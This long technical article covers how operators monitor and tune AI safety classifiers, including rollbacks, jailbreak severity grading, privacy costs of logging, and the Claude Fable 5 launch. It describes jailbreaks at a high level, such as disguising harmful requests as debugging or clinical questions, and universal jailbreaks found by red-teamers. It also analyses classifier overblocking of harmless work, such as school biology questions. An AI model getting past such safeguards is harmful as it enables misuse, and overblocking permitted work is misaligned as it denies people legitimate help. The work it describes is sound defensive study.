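OpenAI had meant the GPT-4o update to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, so users lost little when OpenAI rolled it back. Rolling back an update that closes a security hole can do more harm. Suppose attackers find a jailbreak and use it to cause 40 additional harmful exchanges a day on the example service. The operator releases an update that blocks all 40 but also flags 4,910 more harmless debugging requests a day. Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off when it fixed the jailbreak that outside researchers had found in Fable 5's safeguards. Restoring the old version would end the extra overblocking but reopen the hole. More attackers may know the technique by then, so there could be well over 40 additional harmful exchanges a day.

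The old version may not work. If it relies on a probe fitted to the previous main model, the operator would have to restore that model too. If the written policy has changed since, the old version will enforce rules that no longer apply.

The operator should therefore keep a collection of known jailbreaks and, whenever it adds one, test every earlier version against the whole collection. Only a version that blocks every serious jailbreak is safe to return to, and after a major fix there may be no such earlier version. The operator can prepare for this by releasing the fix as a small separate classifier that runs beside the main one. If an update to the main classifier then misbehaves, engineers can undo it and leave the fix running. Running a second classifier takes more computing power, and it doesn't help when the fix itself causes the overblocking.

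### Other responses and their costs

The table compares several responses to the debugging problem. The service now receives 140 harmful exchanges a day, and the updated classifier catches 130 of them.

| Response | Harmless exchanges affected each day | Harmful exchanges the main model answers each day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the update | 9,820 refused | 10 |
| Restore the old version | 4,910 refused | 50 |
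| Restore it for debugging only | 4,910 refused | 10 to 50 |
| Keep the update and use fallback | 9,820 get a weaker model | 10 |
| Suspend the model | 9,999,900 unanswered | 0 |

Restoring the old version avoids blocking about 123 harmless requests for every harmful one it lets through. That tradeoff is hardly acceptable if the harmful requests are for ransomware.

Restoring it only for debugging may not work for long, because attackers can disguise their requests as debugging. Few of the 40 might look like debugging at first, but nearly all of them could within a week. An exemption for customers whose identity the operator has checked is harder to exploit than one for a subject such as debugging.

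Moving the threshold is quick because it needs no new software, and the operator can use stored scores to predict how many more exchanges will be flagged. It works best for small corrections. In the earlier sampling example, 8 of the 10 daily misses were among 50,000 exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Flagging all 50,000 would stop those 8 but also block 49,992 harmless exchanges. Lowering the threshold would do almost nothing against a jailbreak that makes harmful requests score like ordinary ones, as Leong's altered prompts did.

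The operator can also restrict access for particular accounts. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily limit a customer's access to its most capable cybersecurity models while it reviews suspicious activity. This affects far fewer people than a suspension, but each mistake cuts someone off from the whole model. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first reports of bans from Codex to 12 October. One affected user had been reverse-engineering Samsung smart TVs. Two weeks later, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming.

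Suspending the model is the only response in the table that stops every harmful answer, but it also stops all legitimate use. Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after a suspension.

Before choosing any of these, engineers should check that the classifier is at fault. When some Codex users reported that their usage limits were running out too fast, OpenAI traced part of the problem to its fraud-prevention systems, so restoring an old safeguard classifier wouldn't have helped those users.

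### Fallback and the Codex rerouting incident

A single flag can affect much more than one answer, even when the response is fallback, which seems to be the mildest option. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Fable or Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, the request runs again on the older Opus 4.8. The session then stays on that model until the user switches back, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026). If each of the example service's 4,910 false flags left 20 later exchanges on a weaker model, about 98,000 exchanges a day would be affected, or 1% of traffic, although the flag rate would still be 0.05%.

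OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, had trouble with fallback to an older model in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk rules. The company warned at launch that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated its classifiers. On 12 February, a paying user noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs, which recorded that the older GPT-5.2 had answered, and posted them in the Hacker News thread *Ask HN* (2026). OpenAI had not notified the user of the switch. The rerouting later resumed, even though the user had verified their identity with OpenAI.

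*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request. After repeated flags, OpenAI could also reroute all requests from an account until the user obtained approval or the restriction ended. Rerouted requests went to GPT-5.2, which was worse at coding and stricter about security topics, so a security professional could be rerouted and then refused anyway.

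The logs are good evidence that this user was rerouted, but they don't show how many others were affected, or whether the cause was a software fault or a badly chosen threshold. An operator can avoid that uncertainty by recording which model answered each exchange and which version of the classifier sent it there. The operator could then count the affected users within minutes and tell them.

Codex had trouble with false positives again in July. According to Vaughan's personal blog, which is weak evidence for the details, these blocked legitimate development work and forced an emergency rollback within four days. The GPT-4o rollback took a similar amount of time. Rules written in advance can shorten the part of this delay spent deciding.

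### Loosening slowly and tightening quickly

An engineer should be able to tighten a safeguard on suspicion and have someone review the decision afterwards, but loosening one should wait for labelled evidence. A mistaken loosening can go unnoticed, and the operator can't take back the answers that attackers have received. Users soon complain if a safeguard is wrongly tightened, and the operator can undo the change.

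The most useful evidence comes from the flags that the looser setting would release, which the operator can find by running that setting in shadow. Suppose it would release 480 flagged exchanges a day, and reviewers read 100 of them and find none harmful. By the rule of three, up to 3% could still be harmful, or about 14 a day, which would more than double the example service's 10 daily misses. If reviewers read 300 and find none harmful, the limit falls to about 5 a day. The 300 should come from many accounts.

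OpenAI also delays loosening some safeguards. It explains on a help page that a thumbs-down on a wrongly blocked answer doesn't immediately remove the checks on an account. It asks people who are repeatedly blocked to send its support staff the exact message they received.

A classifier that is easy to tighten and hard to loosen will become steadily stricter. If one emergency tightening a month raises false positives by 5% and nobody undoes the changes, the service will block about 80% more harmless exchanges after a year. Every emergency tightening therefore needs a review date, such as three days later. By then, reviewers should have labelled a sample of the new flags, and the person responsible has to justify keeping the change or reverse it.

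### Rules for the example service

The following rules are an example, and another service would need different limits. The severity levels in the third row come from Anthropic's draft scale, described below. The limits in the last two rows are the error-budget alarms from the previous section.

| Metric | Limit | Duration | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges without a valid score, in any segment | Over 1%, and at least 20 | 5 minutes | Send the segment to the fallback model until scoring works | Engineer on call |
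| Planted attacks that get through | 46 of 300 | 1 day | Restore the newest version that blocks all known serious jailbreaks, or lower the threshold | Engineer on call, with a review by the safety lead within 3 days |
| Confirmed jailbreak | Level 3 or 4 | None | Send the affected subject to the fallback model, and restrict access if that isn't enough | Safety lead |
| Flags in one segment | 4 standard deviations above normal | 2 hours | Use fallback for flagged requests and start labelling | Engineer on call, but the safety lead approves any loosening |
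| False positives, whole service | 3,600 | 1 hour | Label the flags that the previous version would release, and restore it if it is safe | Safety lead |
| False positives, whole service | 18,000 | 3 days | Retrain the classifier or raise its threshold in the next staged release | Product lead proposes, safety lead approves |

The on-call engineer can tighten the safeguard alone, but can't loosen it. The safety lead shouldn't also be responsible for increasing the number of users, because loosening the safeguard is the easiest way to do that.

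### Testing the rules on three cases

In the first case, flags on laboratory biology questions rise from 10 an hour to 30 after an update. After two hours, the engineer on call switches the flagged requests from refusal to fallback, so researchers at least get an answer. The previous version, running in shadow, would release about 20 of the 30 flagged requests each hour, so reviewers need about 15 hours to collect and label 300 such requests.

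If none of the 300 flags is harmful, and the previous version still blocks every known serious jailbreak, the safety lead can restore it for that segment. Up to 5 harmful exchanges a day might then get through. For laboratory biology, the safety lead could reasonably decide this is too many and ask for more labels first. During the wait, 20 researchers an hour would get a weaker answer, which is a modest harm. If many of the flags are harmful, the update is blocking a surge in attacks and should stay in place.

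In the second case, an outside researcher reports a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as clinical questions. The safety team reproduces it and grades it at level 3. The safety lead checks that the jailbreak doesn't get equally dangerous answers from the fallback model, then sends all clinical questions there. The service receives 50,000 clinical questions a day, so 100,000 would get weaker answers during a two-day repair. If 80% of them come from hospitals that the operator has verified, exempting those accounts reduces the number to 20,000. The repair then goes out through the short stage for urgent fixes.

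In the third case, the flags triple on the same afternoon that the team confirms the jailbreak. Before restoring the previous version, the team should run the jailbreak against it, even if the labels already justify a rollback under the rule about false positives. If that version blocks the jailbreak and the other serious ones in the collection, restoring it solves both problems, and the safety lead can do so without waiting for the labels. If the jailbreak gets past both versions, the rule about jailbreaks takes priority. Clinical questions go to the fallback model, and the operator loosens nothing that the jailbreak could exploit until it has a fix.

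The rules are hardest to apply when the repair itself causes a new spike in flagged requests the next day. The operator can't return to the previous version, however bad the overblocking gets, because that version has a known hole. The operator can instead use fallback for the flagged requests and retrain the repair on the harmless ones that reviewers find.

### Grading a jailbreak's severity

Applying rules like these requires a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

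The grade depends on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Output that only an expert could sort into good and bad scores lower.
- Breadth is how many different attacks the technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
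- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0. Otherwise, the assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a provisional level. They may raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it because one answer was dangerous enough by itself, because no quick repair exists, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another open weakness.

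Raising the level has to be allowed because the total doesn't show whether one score is extreme. A jailbreak with a capability gain of 4 and zeros elsewhere has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis, but it could be far more dangerous. The ban on lowering the level makes it harder for a company to avoid an expensive response by calling a finding minor. But a company that grades its own jailbreaks could still give them low scores on the axes.

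Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021, to explain how a jailbreak's grade depends on timing. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate level 0 today, because every scanner detects the vulnerability. An operator that regrades its old jailbreaks may therefore find that an earlier version of its classifier has become safe to restore.

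Each level of the scale could directly trigger a response. The operator might add a level 1 jailbreak to its planted prompts and fix it in the next ordinary release, and fix a level 2 jailbreak within a week. Level 3 would trigger the emergency rule above, and at level 4 the operator would restrict or suspend the model within the hour. Because the provisional level can only go up, the operator could act on it immediately and discuss later whether to raise it. The operator should also consider how many people already use the jailbreak, which none of the four axes measures. Biological weapons would need a separate scale.

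Without a shared scale, outsiders can't easily judge a company's decision. Before the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, participants in a competition found 6 complete and 14 partial universal jailbreaks, techniques meant to work on most forbidden requests. The blogger thezvi reports in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI judged them "not blocking". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found another after 10 hours of work. It worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests when testers could try each one 200 times. These jailbreaks would probably score high for breadth, but "not blocking" could mean that they gave attackers little new capability or that OpenAI was relying on its other safeguards.

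### A safety case that monitoring keeps valid

A safety case is a structured argument that a system will avoid unacceptable outcomes. A company can write one before launch, but later changes in traffic can undermine it. Sandoval and Topcu build on a 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues in which the developer keeps checking the argument while the system is in use. Their central claim is that the classifier's adherence, the share of its verdicts that agree with the written policy, stays above a fixed minimum. If monitoring raises an alarm, the operator has to repair the system to keep the claim valid.

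Adherence alone would be a bad measure for the example service. The classifier makes 4,920 errors in 10 million exchanges, so its adherence is 99.951%. Switching it off would leave only 100 errors, all misses, and raise adherence to 99.999%. When they test repairs, Sandoval and Topcu avoid this problem by setting separate limits for missed harm and overblocking, and a safety case should do the same.

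The example service's argument could rest on three safety claims: every segment gets valid scores, fewer than 46 of the 300 daily planted attacks get through, and no jailbreak at level 3 or above remains open. Each claim corresponds to one of the rules, so the operator already knows what to do when a claim fails. It has to limit what the model does or who can use it until it can make the claim again. This makes it harder for the operator to leave a known hole open just to avoid annoying customers.

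All three of the argument's claims could be true even while attackers were using a jailbreak that nobody had reported and that no planted prompt resembled. The operator can make this less likely by regularly searching recent traffic for new kinds of attack, which requires storing what users wrote.

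## What monitoring costs in privacy and how the cost can be cut

An operator can tell from daily totals alone that a classifier has stopped working. To find an unknown jailbreak, a person or a machine has to read what users wrote. Stored conversations can leak, and a court can order the operator to hand them over, so the operator should keep the least revealing data that still lets it detect the problem it is looking for.

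### Four levels of data

| Data kept | Faults it can reveal | Faults it leaves hidden | What a leak, a court order or a curious employee could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of exchanges and flags in each segment | A classifier that has stopped, or a jump or slow rise in flags | Whether the flags are right, and nearly all misses | Very little, unless a segment contains only one customer |
| Scores with the time, account, segment and software version | Retries, accounts with many borderline requests, users sent to the wrong model | Whether any score is right | Who used the service, when, and what the classifier suspected them of |
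| Conversations that only machines read | Misses that a stronger classifier recognises, and past uses of a newly found jailbreak | Mistakes that all the machines make | Everything users wrote, if someone gets past the access controls |
| Conversations that people read | False positives, misses in the sample, and mistakes by automated reviewers | Misses that nobody selects for reading | The same text, plus whatever reviewers remember or copy |

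Counts become much more useful when the operator adds planted attack prompts and known harmless questions, because the operator can then measure both missed attacks and wrongly blocked questions without storing any user text.

Scores with metadata can harm people even though they contain no text. In the example service, 4,910 of the 5,000 daily flags are false, so a leaked list of flagged accounts would mostly name innocent people, and an employer or investigator who saw it might not know that. Some metadata also remains under zero data retention, an agreement that the provider doesn't store a customer's requests and answers after processing them. Anthropic temporarily keeps limited metadata and hashed prompts (codes computed from the text) for customers who turn on prompt caching, which speeds up repeated requests.

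Measuring misses intrudes on privacy far more than measuring overblocking does. In the earlier sampling example, reviewers read about 6,250 private exchanges from just below the threshold for each miss they found, whereas nearly every flag they read was a false positive.

The operator also has to decide which conversations to store. Over 30 days, the example service would store 300 million exchanges if it kept everything. If it kept only flagged exchanges, it would store 150,000, but none of the harmful ones that the classifier missed. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a flagged-only policy for most OpenAI models on its Bedrock platform, under which Amazon stores the flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. That traffic is enough to study overblocking, but searching it for a new jailbreak would find only the attempts that the classifier had already caught.

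A compromise is to keep all flags plus everything from a random 1% of accounts. If attackers use a new jailbreak 40 times a day from many accounts, a month of that sample would contain about 12 uses. The operator could estimate a total of between 600 and 2,100 uses, but it couldn't identify most of the attackers. For misuse spread over many requests, sampling whole accounts is better than sampling single exchanges, because the sample then contains either all of a project or none of it.

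### What the law allows and what a court can demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a rule known as data minimisation. They may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The regulation sets no number of days, so each company has to justify its own retention period. The regulation still applies when account names are replaced with codes if the company can link the codes to people, so scores with metadata are usually personal data. It doesn't apply to counts that nobody can trace to a person.

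A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users and API customers, except API customers with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI did not store. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing those details gives limited protection, because people often describe their job, town and illness in the same chat.

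If a similar order suspended deletion at the example service for the same period, about four and a half months, the service's 30-day store would grow from 300 million exchanges to about 1.7 billion. An operator that promises deletion after 30 days should therefore assume it may have to keep the data much longer.

### The dispute over zero data retention

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required that prompts and answers for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability be stored for 30 days. The rule applied on Anthropic's own platform and on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Consumer plans didn't change because Anthropic already kept those conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which had to give that up to use the new models.

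Anthropic's main reason was to detect misuse spread over many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists reducing false positives as another stated purpose. It also notes that the 30-day window matches one in a White House executive order on AI, and suggests that safety monitoring and government visibility are now closely linked. The match is weak evidence of this because the order concerns companies sharing their models with the government before release, not their customers' conversations.

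By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged something. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access, but it deters a curious employee only if somebody checks it. Eligible customers can get their own access logs and control the encryption keys. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

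Anthropic expected the rule to hurt its sales. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which the company called the rule essential but predicted that customers would dislike it, and warned of real risks to the business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Anthropic probably believes its own argument for storage, since it accepted that risk, but this doesn't show that 30 days is the right period or that Anthropic has to hold the data itself.

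#### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previews a different arrangement called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related conversations. The text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys only the customer holds. The customer receives any alert in full, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity and uses those to decide whether to act against the account.

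Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that a system has to keep some information to detect patterns across conversations, but they disagreed about who should hold it. An analyst at Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert.

#### Anthropic's change of course

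Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Many understood the case for storing data but found it difficult to use a model whose provider kept theirs. Some work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety.

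Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can store the data in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send any flags directly to the customer. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options. Anthropic does not charge for these options, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

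The company planned to phase in the system and make it broadly available later in the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that all other customers still need 30-day storage unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception. The company was therefore willing to do without storage it had called essential, at least temporarily and for customers whose eligibility it had checked.

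#### What OpenAI delivered

By 23 November, OpenAI had moved from a preview to published documentation, which cites an appendix of the white paper that the company had promised for September. The documentation also lets OpenAI withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. The customer's data then falls under one of two other arrangements (the last two rows of the table).

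| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with every option on | The customer | The customer |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Machines only, unless the law requires human review |
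| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | OpenAI reviewers |

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions are closer than they seemed in August, because OpenAI can keep and read some customers' text when it judges the danger serious, and Anthropic has a way to leave the text with the customer.

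"Zero" data retention also has a permanent exception. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps for human review any images that a classifier flags as such, regardless of the customer's settings.

### Measuring errors when the provider can't read the flags

Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives. If the reviewer works for the customer, the provider doesn't learn the result unless the customer reports it. Microsoft warns its Azure customers that abuse detection may be less accurate without human review.

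Suppose half of the example service's traffic moves to customers who store their own data, and alerts from that half double. The provider can see the rise and the categories involved. But it can't read 50 flags, as it normally could, to learn whether the classifier has begun to flag harmless work or attackers have arrived. It could instead study its consumer traffic, which neither company's new arrangement covers, but consumers such as students make different requests from businesses such as banks.

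Customers can answer part of the question themselves. A customer with 100,000 exchanges a day would have about 50 flags a day, or 1,500 a month, if its traffic were typical of the example service, which is plenty for measuring its own overblocking. But it would have only about three misses a month, so it could learn almost nothing about the miss rate, even with a perfect way to find them. A hundred such customers would together have 300 misses a month, but only the provider can combine their results.

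The provider could ask each customer to label a random sample of its flags and send back only totals. The private text would stay with the customer, as it did with SpamAssassin's volunteers. The totals should separate blocks due to the safety margin from unintended ones, and should include the number of alerts that nobody has reviewed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that staffing the alert queue is now the customer's job, and an understaffed security team could leave most of the queue unread. If the provider counted unread alerts as harmless, it would loosen the classifier for no good reason.

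Labels from a hundred companies won't follow one standard. To check them, the provider could put 50 invented cases with known answers into each customer's queue. If a team gets 45 right, its measured accuracy is 90%, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from 79% to 96%. That range is too wide for correcting the team's totals, though the test would expose a team that had misunderstood the policy.

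Customers also have reasons to call flags harmless. A business that resells the model may not want to report its own users, and an employee misusing the model may be the reviewer's colleague, or even the reviewer. OpenAI's design limits this problem because OpenAI still receives the category and severity of each alert. A provider that received nothing would depend entirely on the customer's honesty.

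The provider could also run a new classifier in shadow mode on text in the customer's storage and collect only the number of exchanges on which the old and new versions disagree. This count would show how much would change, but people would still have to read those exchanges to find out which version was right.

Customers would need assurance that the software did nothing else. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses two technologies that could provide it. Confidential computing processes data in a part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't read, and remote attestation gives outsiders cryptographic proof of which software is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems. Updates matter especially for safeguards, because if every customer had to approve new software before it could run,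 a fix for a jailbreak would reach some of them late.

Appeals give the provider access to the text again, but only when the customer chooses to share it. OpenAI's customers can share text to explain legitimate activity. Like other appeals, these cases are a biased sample, because customers will tend to share the ones that make them look innocent.

### Reading summaries instead of conversations

Machines can also summarise large numbers of conversations so that people never have to read them. Anthropic researchers described such a system, called Clio, in December 2024. It works in four steps:

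1. A language model extracts a few facts from each conversation, such as its topic and language, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. The system groups conversations with similar topics into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and short summary for each cluster. The system discards clusters with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for identifying information.
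4. The system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from a broad subject such as programming to a narrower one.

Clio can help find errors in a safety classifier because it rates each cluster of conversations separately. The researchers compared Clio's ratings of how concerning the conversations were with how often the existing classifiers had flagged them, and the two mostly agreed. The classifiers had sometimes missed harmful translation requests in clusters that Clio rated as more concerning. They had also flagged conversations that Clio rated as less concerning, in which people asked for help with their own CVs, programmers asked about security or web scraping, and players worked out combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons.

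Nobody would have created a Dungeons & Dragons segment in advance, so this is good evidence that clustering can find unexpected overblocking. It doesn't give an error rate, because Clio's assessment comes from a language model that may also be wrong. An operator could check a suspicious cluster with made-up questions, as in the beekeeping example, without opening any conversations.

Clio also identified a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation would have revealed the network.

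The protection against identifying people also limits what Clio can find. Suppose a cluster needs at least 100 different users to appear. In the example service, the 1,900 school biology questions flagged each day would easily qualify, but the system would discard a cluster for a jailbreak that 25 people use 40 times a day. If the system instead merged those exchanges with thousands of ordinary chemistry questions, the summary would describe the chemistry. The operator could lower the minimum for a few authorised investigators, but their summaries would then be more likely to identify someone.

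Summaries reduce how much text people read, but they don't reduce how much the company stores, because the machine needs the full text to write them. Anthropic excluded customers with zero data retention from Clio's analysis, so the results couldn't reveal overblocking that affected only those customers.

### Why differential privacy hides rare events

A minimum cluster size offers no firm guarantee. If a cluster disappears from a report on the day one customer leaves, a reader could work out that the customer belonged to it. Differential privacy prevents such inferences by adding random noise to every published figure. A method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results *S*,

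$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

The smaller *ε* is, the less any one person can affect the result. With *ε* = 0.1, adding or removing a person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11.

To publish a count, the operator can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,m}{\varepsilon}$$

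where *m* is the most that one person can add to the count. If the operator counts each account once and sets *ε* to 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14. That hardly matters for 1,900 accounts with blocked biology questions. But if investigators confirm 10 accounts with misses one day and 20 the next, the noise could easily hide the doubling.

Repeated reports require more noise because their privacy losses add up. The simplest way to keep the total loss at 0.1 over 30 daily reports is to divide it equally among the days, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to about 420. Even a 7% rise from 5,000 flagged accounts, or 350 accounts, would then be smaller than the typical noise.

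Differential privacy guarantees that one person's data makes almost no difference to the published result, but a monitor for rare misuse has to react to one person. More computing power or better statistics can't fully remove this conflict. The operator should therefore use differential privacy for figures that leave the company or circulate widely inside it, such as overblocking rates by country. The alarm for missed misuse should use exact counts that only a few people can see.

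### When privacy controls slow a repair

Strict access rules can also prolong a fault. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of request. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, but after Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.

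In its account of the incident that September, Anthropic listed its own privacy practices among the difficulties. Its controls limited when engineers could open users' conversations, particularly conversations that nobody had submitted as feedback. So the engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to identify and reproduce the bugs.

Privacy controls were only one cause of the delay. Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic didn't estimate how much sooner engineers would have found the bugs with freer access, so the incident is good evidence that privacy controls slow debugging, but not of how much. An engineer who can't read blocked requests would have the same trouble explaining a jump in a safeguard classifier's false positives, although these bugs weren't in a safeguard classifier.

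Users can help by choosing to share conversations, as Anthropic asked them to do. A fault affecting 0.8% of the example service's traffic would produce 80,000 bad answers a day. Even if users reported only one in 1,000 of them and attached the conversation, engineers would have 80 examples a day.

Users won't volunteer conversations in which the classifier missed a harmful request, so the operator needs emergency access to stored conversations to investigate these failures. The operator could require two people to approve each use, limit access to the accounts under investigation, and end access automatically after a few hours. Someone outside the team should check the access log, because engineers under pressure to fix a fault will be tempted to open more than they need.

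## The launch of Claude Fable 5 as a test of these methods

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards deliberately stricter than it wanted to keep them, and spent the following months adjusting them. Outsiders exposed several of the problems. Anthropic published far more about what its classifiers should block than about how often they were wrong.

### A strict launch

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which at first went only to a small group of security partners. Fable 5 added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic had tried cybersecurity safeguards on Opus 4.7 in April, but the Fable 5 launch post describes no shadow run or canary release of the new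 classifiers, and the model became available everywhere on the same day.

Anthropic wrote in that post that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Because the figure was published on launch day, it probably describes tests or early customers, whose work may differ from the public's. It is also a share of sessions rather than exchanges. If people used the example service in sessions of 20 exchanges, 5% of sessions would be 25,000 a day. Even with only one flag in each of those sessions, the service would have five times its normal number of flags.

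The average also can't show who loses access to the model. If 4% of sessions concerned security or biology and all of them fell back, the average would still be under 5%. The security firm CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5* objects that the 5% "is the job" for people in security, though most office workers would hardly notice it.

The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes complaints on GitHub and social media about blocked harmless prompts, some of them the user's first message. Text that the users never typed may have triggered these blocks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also check memory, files and search results, so even a greeting can be checked along with material from a whole project.

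The launch post included test results on missed attacks. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. These results are good evidence that the safeguards were hard to beat, but they don't measure the miss rate in live traffic.

### The invisible safeguard

Another safeguard, invisible to users, covered requests about developing frontier AI models. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a report on its safety and abilities. It estimated there that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 3,000 exchanges a day in the example service.

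The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes several critics. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Anthropic argued that the safeguard avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

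By the next day, Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company then revised the system card to describe an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

People learned about this safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it, and user reports would probably never have exposed it. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. If the classifier had mistaken their work for frontier AI development, they would have received worse answers with no block to appeal. Anthropic could still have reviewed a sample of the flags itself, but it would not have received the complaints that reveal groups nobody thought to track.

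Attackers can probe a visible safeguard more easily. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers to respond to new threats.

### An outside test of 120 questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated, anonymous test, gives the clearest public figures on blocking by subject. The tester used Claude Code to give Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, an academic benchmark. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same setup, so the questions and the test software didn't cause the blocks.

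The last column below shows 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* counts.

| Subject | Blocked | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| School biology | 15 of 15 | 80–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 48–89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36–80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 30–75% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–20% |
| School mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0–8% |

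The tester's main finding was that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to establish that, since a gap this large would appear about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. The 36% total is even less informative because it depends on how many of the eight subjects concern biology or chemistry.

The near-total blocking of school biology is much more certain. The tester is anonymous, but Anthropic later confirmed that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. The classifier was therefore working as Anthropic intended even when it blocked a harmless question about giraffes and natural selection, so the result isn't evidence of miscalibration.

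One test result didn't match the launch announcement. Blocked questions returned an error message about the usage policy instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. The tester ran each question as an automated command, so a missing setting may explain this. But when several AI agents run together, one such error could stop the whole job. An operator that measured only the flag rate would count these errors as successful fallbacks.

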